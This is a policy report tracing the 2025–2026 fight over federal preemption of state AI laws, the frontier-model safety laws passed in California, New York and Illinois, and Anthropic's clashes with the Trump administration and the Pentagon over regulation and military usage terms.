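Public supporters of the ban included Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI. All three wanted uniform national rules and thought a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up. Lutnick said the provision would let companies build technology for the military and critical industries without interference from "anti-innovation politicians".

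Supporters of the ban also tried to make the issue partisan. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that it would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bills ban on state*. When Cruz withdrew the compromise before the vote, he blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted "woke AI", but did not mention the many Republican officials who had opposed him.

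Republican opponents of the ban on state AI laws included 17 governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Sanders defended the right of states to regulate AI and presented her opposition as loyalty, calling the vote against the ban a win for Republican governors and for Trump's bill. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky told Privacy Daily that he disliked federal orders to the states on any subject (*Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal*, 2025). Senator Josh Hawley, who had long attacked the large technology companies, also opposed the ban.

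Davis reached a different audience through Steve Bannon's podcast, where he told listeners to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Many conservatives already believed that social media companies had suppressed their views during the pandemic, and they didn't want to do the industry another favor. Thierer thought this anger at Big Tech had decided the outcome. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the ban, said conservatives all wanted to beat China and disagreed only about how.

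### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump publicly asked Congress for a single federal standard, in the defense bill or a separate one, which gave Republicans the cue they had lacked in July.

Republicans remained split over the ban on state AI laws. Greene wrote that states must keep the right to make their own. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Sacks represented Big Tech and Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and child safety groups. Congress passed the defense bill in December without the ban. This is weaker evidence of Republican resistance than the ban's collapse in July, because the defense bill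 needed Democratic votes in the Senate, while in July Republicans could have passed the ban on their own.

### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. His order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them, and look for existing federal laws that might override state laws. The order could not itself cancel a state law, because a president has no such power.

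The order repeats Cruz's arguments about a patchwork of state laws and about competition, and also says that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. The only example it names is a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. It does not discuss laws on catastrophic risk. But it directs the Commerce Department to identify laws that make developers disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment, which could include laws that require developers to publish safety plans.

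Sacks said that the administration would leave child safety laws alone. The order exempts those laws, along with state laws on data centers and on states' own purchases of AI, but only from the legislation that Trump's aides were to draft for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

Republican critics remained opposed. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, argued that an executive order could not stop states from regulating AI and said that Florida would continue to do so (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" in a post he later deleted. Among Democrats, Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, and Senator Ed Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act to stop agencies from spending money on the order.

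### What the order achieved

Most of the order's parts moved slowly. National Law Review described three as stalled in May 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports what happened next.

| Instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Attorney general to form a task force to challenge state laws | Formed January 9, 2026; the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
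| Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11 | Still unfinished in May |
| Commerce Department to deny listed states some leftover broadband money | Could not take effect without the list |
| Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard | Stalled in May; its deadline ran from publication of the list |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state rules on models' "truthful outputs" | Voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a draft |
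| Trump's aides to propose a federal law | Published a framework on March 20 |

The Colorado case is the main test of the litigation strategy. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on April 9, arguing among other things that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change its Grok model's output. The Justice Department joined two weeks later with its own claim that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, 2026). The law did exempt AI systems that companies used to increase diversity. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's press statement did not mention the new task force, so it is unclear how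 much the order influenced the decision to join.

On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter law that relies mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it dropped important requirements for safety and testing. The administration got much of what it wanted, but the suit was probably not the main cause. Polis, a Democrat, had expressed reservations when he signed the original law in 2024. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) names five other leading Colorado Democrats who had pressed the legislature to delay that law, and a group that Polis convened had proposed revisions in March, before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have sped up the revisions. By July, when the FTC argued in a draft statement that federal law could override laws like Colorado's, the state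 had already replaced its law.

In late July xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people. The private suit rested on xAI's own constitutional claims. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied that there were worthy debates about AI policy but that "this is not one of them", according to WTOP News' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026).

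The threat to withhold money may have discouraged some state legislators from proposing laws, though that effect would be hard to detect. It did not stop states in general. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026, and its Democratic governor signed it despite the trade group's request for a veto.

### The four-page framework

The March 20 framework was a set of recommendations to Congress with no legal force. It proposed overriding state AI laws that were too burdensome, along with popular goals such as protecting children and limiting rises in electricity costs. Under the framework, states could keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws, and local governments could still decide where data centers went. But states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*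 (2026). The framework also opposed states punishing developers when somebody else used a model to break the law.

House Republican leaders immediately endorsed the White House's proposal. Blackburn, whose withdrawal had defeated the ban nine months earlier, called it a roadmap and welcomed the administration to the discussion. Chilson saw it as an attempt to win over more groups by giving each of them something. WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat from New Jersey, objected that it lacked strong accountability for AI companies.

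Republicans also considered adding preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* called this their third try. By the summer the most serious proposal was a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that combined limits on state laws with federal safety duties. The original ban had offered nothing in exchange for blocking state laws, so the bill was a large change in what supporters of preemption were prepared to offer.

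### How much of the opposition was about AI safety

Very little of the Republican opposition concerned catastrophic risk. Blackburn talked about children and musicians, while Paul and DeSantis talked about the power of the states. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes, jobs and states' rights as the dissenting Republicans' reasons. Democrats often made similar arguments. Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Another opponent was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

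A few Republicans came closer to the safety advocates' concerns, though most Republican politicians who fought the ban made other arguments. Greene wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, so tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, called the technology "powerful and potentially dangerous". Such arguments had an audience among Republicans. In April 2025, 53 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats told pollsters that AI would threaten the future of humanity, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

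The exemptions are better evidence than the speeches because they indicate what each side thought would satisfy the critics. The compromise of June 2025 exempted laws on child safety and artists' voices, and the December order and the March framework also made exceptions for child safety. None of them exempted laws about frontier models, and a ban on regulating "AI development" applies more directly to those laws than to most others. Blackburn was willing to accept a five-year ban that would have blocked frontier-model laws, and withdrew her support only when she doubted that the ban would protect the laws she cared about.

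Safety advocates therefore benefited from a coalition that mostly wanted other things, and a better-drafted exemption could have split it. Even Republicans who favor safety rules may not insist that states write them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, has proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia opposed broad preemption at a panel in December 2026. But he wanted states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

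## The state safety laws that passed after SB 1047

While Republican leaders in Congress were trying to block state AI laws, three states passed new ones covering frontier models. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 in July 2026. All three governors are Democrats, and Democrats controlled both chambers of each legislature. The laws require less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and some Republicans voted for each of them.

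### SB 53 starts small

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By the spring it contained only two ideas kept from that bill: protection for employees who report dangers, and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. An early committee analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), lists no opponents.

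Wiener's office was already presenting the bill as a response to Donald Trump, whose administration it accused of "shredding the guardrails" that kept Americans safe from AI. All ten Republican senators still voted for this version, which the Senate passed 37–0 on May 28 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

In June, the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto published its final report. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as first steps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener then added safety duties for developers to a bill that the Senate had already passed without them.

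### What SB 53 requires

The final law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same number as in SB 1047. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model assisting with weapons, committing a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

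| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those who spent over $100 million on computing for one large model | Those who train a model of the same size, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish it, and show the attorney general the full text on request | Write, follow and publish it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
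| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers renting enough power for a covered model | No such duty |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost, then 30 percent, mostly after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm required |

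The largest difference is that SB 53 does not include a ban on release. Under SB 53, a company could publish an honest report saying that its model might help someone make a biological weapon and then release the model, as it could have under Biden's executive order. The fines are also much smaller. A first violation involving a model that took $500 million of computing power to train could have brought a $50 million fine under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53. For the smallest company in the "large" category, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

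SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets California's attorney general seek fines against a company for breaking its own published promises before any harm occurs. Wiener had mostly given up that power in the last round of amendments to the earlier bill. A company can still reduce the risk of a fine by promising little.

Wiener weakened the bill further over the summer. Successive versions reproduced by CalMatters show that he dropped an annual outside audit, which would have started in 2030. He replaced a protocol that had to describe testing "in specific detail" with a framework describing how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. He also removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of the models covered. But he added a requirement that developers send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.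 SB 1047's critics had focused on releases, and a company may use its most capable system for months before customers see it.

### The votes on SB 53

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) lists the members on each side of the 59–7 vote on September 12. Adding the members' parties allows a comparison with the final Assembly vote on SB 1047.

| Party and bill | Yes | No | Not voting |
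|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, SB 1047 | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Democrats, SB 53 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Republicans, SB 1047 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Republicans, SB 53 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Republican support rose from 12 to 20 percent of the party's members. Democratic support rose from 74 to 92 percent, and every Democrat who voted was in favor. The milder bill widened the gap between the parties from 62 to 72 points because Democrats were no longer divided. The Republicans who voted yes were Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. Dixon, the senior Republican on the privacy committee, had supported the bill there the day before, when the committee approved it 12–1.

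Even so, the vote was far less partisan than others in the same sitting. A few hours later, 60 Democrats voted for an elections bill, SB 851, and 19 of the 20 Republicans voted against it.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At least five of the eight opponents had voted yes in May, since only three senators had missed that vote. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records only the totals, which would fit eight of the ten Republicans changing sides. The bill's author and the president were the same for both votes. Between the votes, Wiener had added binding duties on developers, a kind of change that Jacobson and colleagues found could drive Republicans away from an AI bill.

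### Why Newsom signed this one

The most obvious explanation for Newsom signing SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 is narrower. The California Legislature's analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch", and the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had sponsored SB 1047, called SB 53 a weaker sequel. However, the main objection in Newsom's veto message was that SB 1047 regulated only the largest models. SB 53 also regulates only the largest models, and its revenue test exempts some of their developers from most duties. If he had meant that objection to be decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

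Before Newsom signed SB 53, Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill* noted that at least part of the industry now supported the legislation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final votes, after taking a more hesitant position in its letter on SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta did not repeat their campaigns against the earlier bill, though OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups remained opposed, partly because they considered a company's size a poor measure of how dangerous its models were.

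The law's text probably explains most of this shift. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks of some kind, so the law largely required them to continue what they were doing. It also applied the same requirements to competitors that had disclosed less, which gave companies such as Anthropic a commercial reason to support it.

Changes in Washington gave Newsom a better argument for acting. His veto message had left room for a California-only approach if Congress did nothing, and since then Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirements. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) justified the law partly by citing "the failure of the federal government" to pass a comprehensive policy. The expert group's response also helped him politically. Its three leaders, including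 Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047, said in a joint statement that the new law moved toward the principles in their report.

The narrower text therefore explains more than the change in national politics does, because it also led much of the industry to support the bill or object less. New York is a useful check on this, because its legislature passed a much stricter bill the same year.

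### New York's RAISE Act

Andrew Gounardes, a fellow Democrat, sponsored Alex Bores's RAISE Act in the New York Senate. The version that both chambers passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. It required developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the attorney general. According to Popular Information, it also required them to ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of economic losses above $1 billion. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

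The New York bill is usually reported to have passed 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. It won more Republican support than either California bill did in its final votes, though it was stricter than SB 53.

Technology companies and investors then focused on Hochul, repeating the objections they had raised to SB 1047 about liability for other people's misuse and conflicting state laws. Supporters replied that large developers had already promised to take most of the precautions in the bill. Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it.

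She signed it on those terms in December, a little over a week after Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws. The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, which is shorter than California's, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the amended act but repeated that they wanted a federal law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

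In California in 2024 and New York in 2025, legislatures passed bills that would have stopped companies from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Democratic governors, not Republican opposition, kept those provisions from becoming law. The companies had a better chance of persuading one governor who worried about investment and jobs than a majority in both chambers. Hochul's signature also suggests that Trump's threats had little effect on a Democratic governor, who could expect her voters to approve if she defied him.

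### Illinois adds an outside audit

Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law follows California's and New York's laws in most respects but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws.

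The Illinois act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Covered developers must publish their safety practices, report serious incidents within 72 hours and protect whistleblowers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the required third-party audits begin a year later.

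An audit fills a gap in the California law. Anyone can read a company's published safety plan, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether its engineers ran the promised tests, whereas an auditor with access to the company's records can. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits check only whether companies meet their own standards. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass every year, while one with an ambitious plan might fail.

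The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that had campaigned for federal preemption, objected that no credible industry of independent AI auditors existed yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Daniel Didech, the Democrat who handled the bill in the House, answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work (Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Accounting firms know how to check whether a company followed a written procedure, but far fewer people have the skills to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was any good. The delay until 2028 gives firms time to hire such people, though they may not.

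The Daily Herald reported that amendments to the bill answered concerns from Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit had to include and how auditors would protect a company's confidential information. Legislators also postponed the start date and specified that private citizens could not sue under the act, which left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

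Illinois passed its law by the most lopsided vote on any of these laws. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives the totals as 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also describes the House vote as unanimous and the Senate vote as nearly so. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for the law. Most Illinois Republican legislators therefore supported it even though Trump had been calling for a single federal standard for more than six months, a clear party cue against state AI laws.

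Voting yes may have carried little political risk for Republicans. They were too few to block the bill, it had already been amended to suit some of them, and safety tests are popular. It is harder to tell what Republicans will do where they decide which bills get a vote and the president's allies can hold them responsible for the outcome.

### Utah and Florida

Utah, where Republicans hold large majorities in both legislative chambers, offered the best test of whether AI safety had become a partisan issue. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, put his safety proposals into HB 286, which would also have required frontier developers to publish plans for protecting children. The bill was closer to SB 53 than to SB 1047, and it cleared its first House committee without opposition.

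In February the White House reportedly sent a Republican leader in the Utah Senate a short memo that said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called the bill unfixable. The administration's general argument, which it had already made to Congress, was that developers needed a single national standard. Fiefia and his supporters replied that Congress had passed no such standard and that Utah had a right to protect its residents in the meantime. The session ended in March without the bill becoming law.

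This is the clearest case so far in which party loyalty seems to have stopped a state safety law. The White House objected to the whole bill instead of asking for changes, and it did so to legislators of its own party, who had more reason than Hochul to fear its displeasure. This evidence isn't proof. Many bills die in Utah's 45-day session, companies could have lobbied against this one, and a Republican legislator might have had doubts about it without any memo. But the bill had a Republican sponsor and early Republican support, and it lost momentum after the president's staff condemned it. No similar message stopped the bills in the Democratic states.

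Florida is an example of Republicans defying Trump on AI regulation, but it is weaker evidence of their views on catastrophic risk. In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" and limits on data centers. His proposals included parental controls over children's chatbot use, notice when a person is talking to a machine, and protection against unauthorized use of someone's name or image. They did not require developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm. The Florida Senate passed a version of the bill of rights in March 2026, but the House did not take it up before the regular session ended. House leaders were more inclined to leave AI to the federal government.

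DeSantis had strong reasons to act, since he had long defended states' authority and was responding to parents and to communities that did not want data centers. He failed because Republicans disagreed among themselves; Democrats had too few seats in either chamber to decide the matter. Both states therefore resembled Congress, where Republicans were more willing to regulate AI to protect children and local communities than to regulate frontier models as such.

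### Is safety law confined to Democratic states?

By July 2026, every state with a comprehensive frontier safety law had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both legislative chambers. Only three of the 16 states under such control that year had passed one. California was also under full Democratic control in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

The map also exaggerates the division between the parties. Republican legislators in New York and Illinois voted for safety laws in large numbers, and a Republican in Utah wrote one. The parties differ most in whether the leaders who control a state's agenda will bring such a bill to a final vote and sign it. Republican leaders who do so may have to oppose the president, while Democratic leaders mainly risk annoying the industry.

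The elections of November 2026 gave Democrats full control of six more states and raised their governorships to 30, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats in those states can now decide which bills reach the floor and pass a frontier law without Republican votes. But they may have other priorities. Many of the party's winning candidates promised to deal with data centers and digital surveillance, and the record of the other 13 states suggests that most new majorities will not start with frontier models.

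Copying SB 53 in six more states would also change little for the companies. Developers publish one safety framework for the whole country, so people in Ohio or Texas can already read the framework that California's law requires. Crowell & Moring describes the three existing laws as essentially a national framework. Another state would add more by requiring something new, as Illinois did with audits, or by restoring the ban that Newsom and Hochul rejected on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A governor who signed such a ban would face the same lobbying they did, but fewer AI companies would threaten to leave the state.

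## Anthropic and the Trump administration

In October 2025, about two weeks after Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks blamed the spread of state AI laws on Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill. By the end of February 2026, Donald Trump had called the company "radical left" and "woke" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Seven months later, Anthropic and five other companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

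### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

The quarrel began with an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had opposed licensing in 2023. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him describing AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

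Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Separately, he accused it of promoting "woke AI", and he and other critics pointed to the former Biden officials on its staff.

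The argument about capture does not depend on Anthropic being insincere. Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is the same for a large company as for a smaller one. Suppose writing a safety plan, following it and reporting incidents costs $5 million a year. That would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer that has just reached SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.07 percent for Anthropic, whose revenue was by then running at $7 billion a year. Anthropic already had a published safety policy and the staff to carry it out, so most of its costs would not have been new.

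Fear of AI increases the advantage, because legislators who believe that AI could kill vast numbers of people will want rules and will ask the leading developers to help write them. Scott Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's changes to SB 1047, and Illinois legislators later amended their bill partly to meet the company's concerns. Exempting small companies helps less than it seems to, because a start-up loses the exemption just as it becomes a serious competitor. Once a state has an office that supervises AI developers, legislators can also lower the exemption threshold or add duties.

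Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, the company's chief executive responded at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to damage start-ups in general, but it does not address start-ups that might build competing models.

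The behavior of other large companies is better evidence against Sacks. Google, Meta and OpenAI had more to protect than Anthropic in 2024, and all three opposed SB 1047. If safety rules reliably shielded established developers, some of them should have welcomed the bill. Regulatory capture is also a more serious worry with licensing, which Anthropic had opposed and OpenAI had requested, than with a law like SB 53.

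### Checking the charges

Anthropic was not "principally responsible" for state AI legislation. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring. Nonprofits sponsored the California frontier-model bills SB 1047 and SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed SB 1047 only hesitantly. But the company did influence the laws it cared about. Amodei wrote that it had proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption. He also claimed that the law exempted every company with revenue below $500 million, though smaller developers of frontier models still have a few duties under it.

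Sacks was right that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Amodei described this as disagreement with "a single proposed amendment", which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1, and said that Anthropic would prefer a uniform federal standard. The vote overstated the opposition to the moratorium, but 17 Republican governors had also opposed it, so Anthropic's position was weak evidence of loyalty to Democrats.

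Anthropic had also hired people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on Biden's National Security Council. Amodei replied that every major AI company hired from both parties and that Anthropic's advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. Officials who have just left government are the most likely to be looking for such jobs, so the hiring is weak evidence of the company's aims. In December 2025 Chhabra, by then Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee with a Republican chairman. His testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra 2025), was on a subject that many Republicans cared about.

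The charge of "woke AI" had the least support. Amodei cited a study in which the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most of its main competitors. He chose the study himself, and it did not cover the models Anthropic was selling by October. But a conservative institute had no obvious reason to flatter the company, and Amodei conceded that anyone could get slanted answers from any model.

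The two sides did disagree about China. Anthropic had praised Trump's plans for data centers and safety testing in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, but had also asked for strict export controls and transparency rules. Amodei now wrote that selling American chips to China endangered America's lead more than a state law did. He named two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley, who agreed with him on chips.

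Both sides then sent party cues. Amodei's statement quoted Vice President Vance approvingly and said that managing AI's effects on society should be "policy over politics". Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn co-founder and a large donor to Democrats, publicly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His support probably did not help the company with Sacks's audience. In December, Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties to try to repair relations (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). Anthropic later put money into the 2026 elections, which made it harder for the company to present itself as a neutral expert.

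### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already arguing with the Pentagon over a contract while Amodei was visiting Washington. The fullest account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, issued that August. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

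Anthropic's terms of use for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person deciding that it should. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

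Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI made it possible to monitor Americans in ways lawmakers had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law would not protect them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

The Pentagon had a strong argument on the principle. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the armed forces fight, within laws that Congress passes and courts interpret. A supplier that forbids some lawful operations makes part of that decision itself, without answering to voters. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company "in real time" for an exception to its limits. Lin treated this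 as an offer of flexibility, since the contract would otherwise have had no exception, but a military planner could reasonably find it alarming because a commander may not have time to call during an attack.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Critics had earlier accused Biden of stretching the Defense Production Act when he used it to require AI companies to report on their models.

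Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that "Leftwing nut jobs" at Anthropic were trying to make the military obey their terms of service instead of the Constitution. He told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, with a six-month transition for agencies that depended on them. Hegseth then accused Anthropic in a post of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He ordered the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defense.

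Civilian agencies complied, including the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The General Services Administration said that it stood with Trump "in rejecting attempts to politicize" national security work. Amodei also saw the dispute as political. In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, he told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its limits.

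The Pentagon kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

### Two rulings a month apart

Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company on August 27. In its *Order* (2026) of April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, and it ruled for the Pentagon on September 25.

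| | Lin's ruling | D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
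| Effect | Struck down the designation, the ban on contractors' other dealings and the order to agencies | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work |

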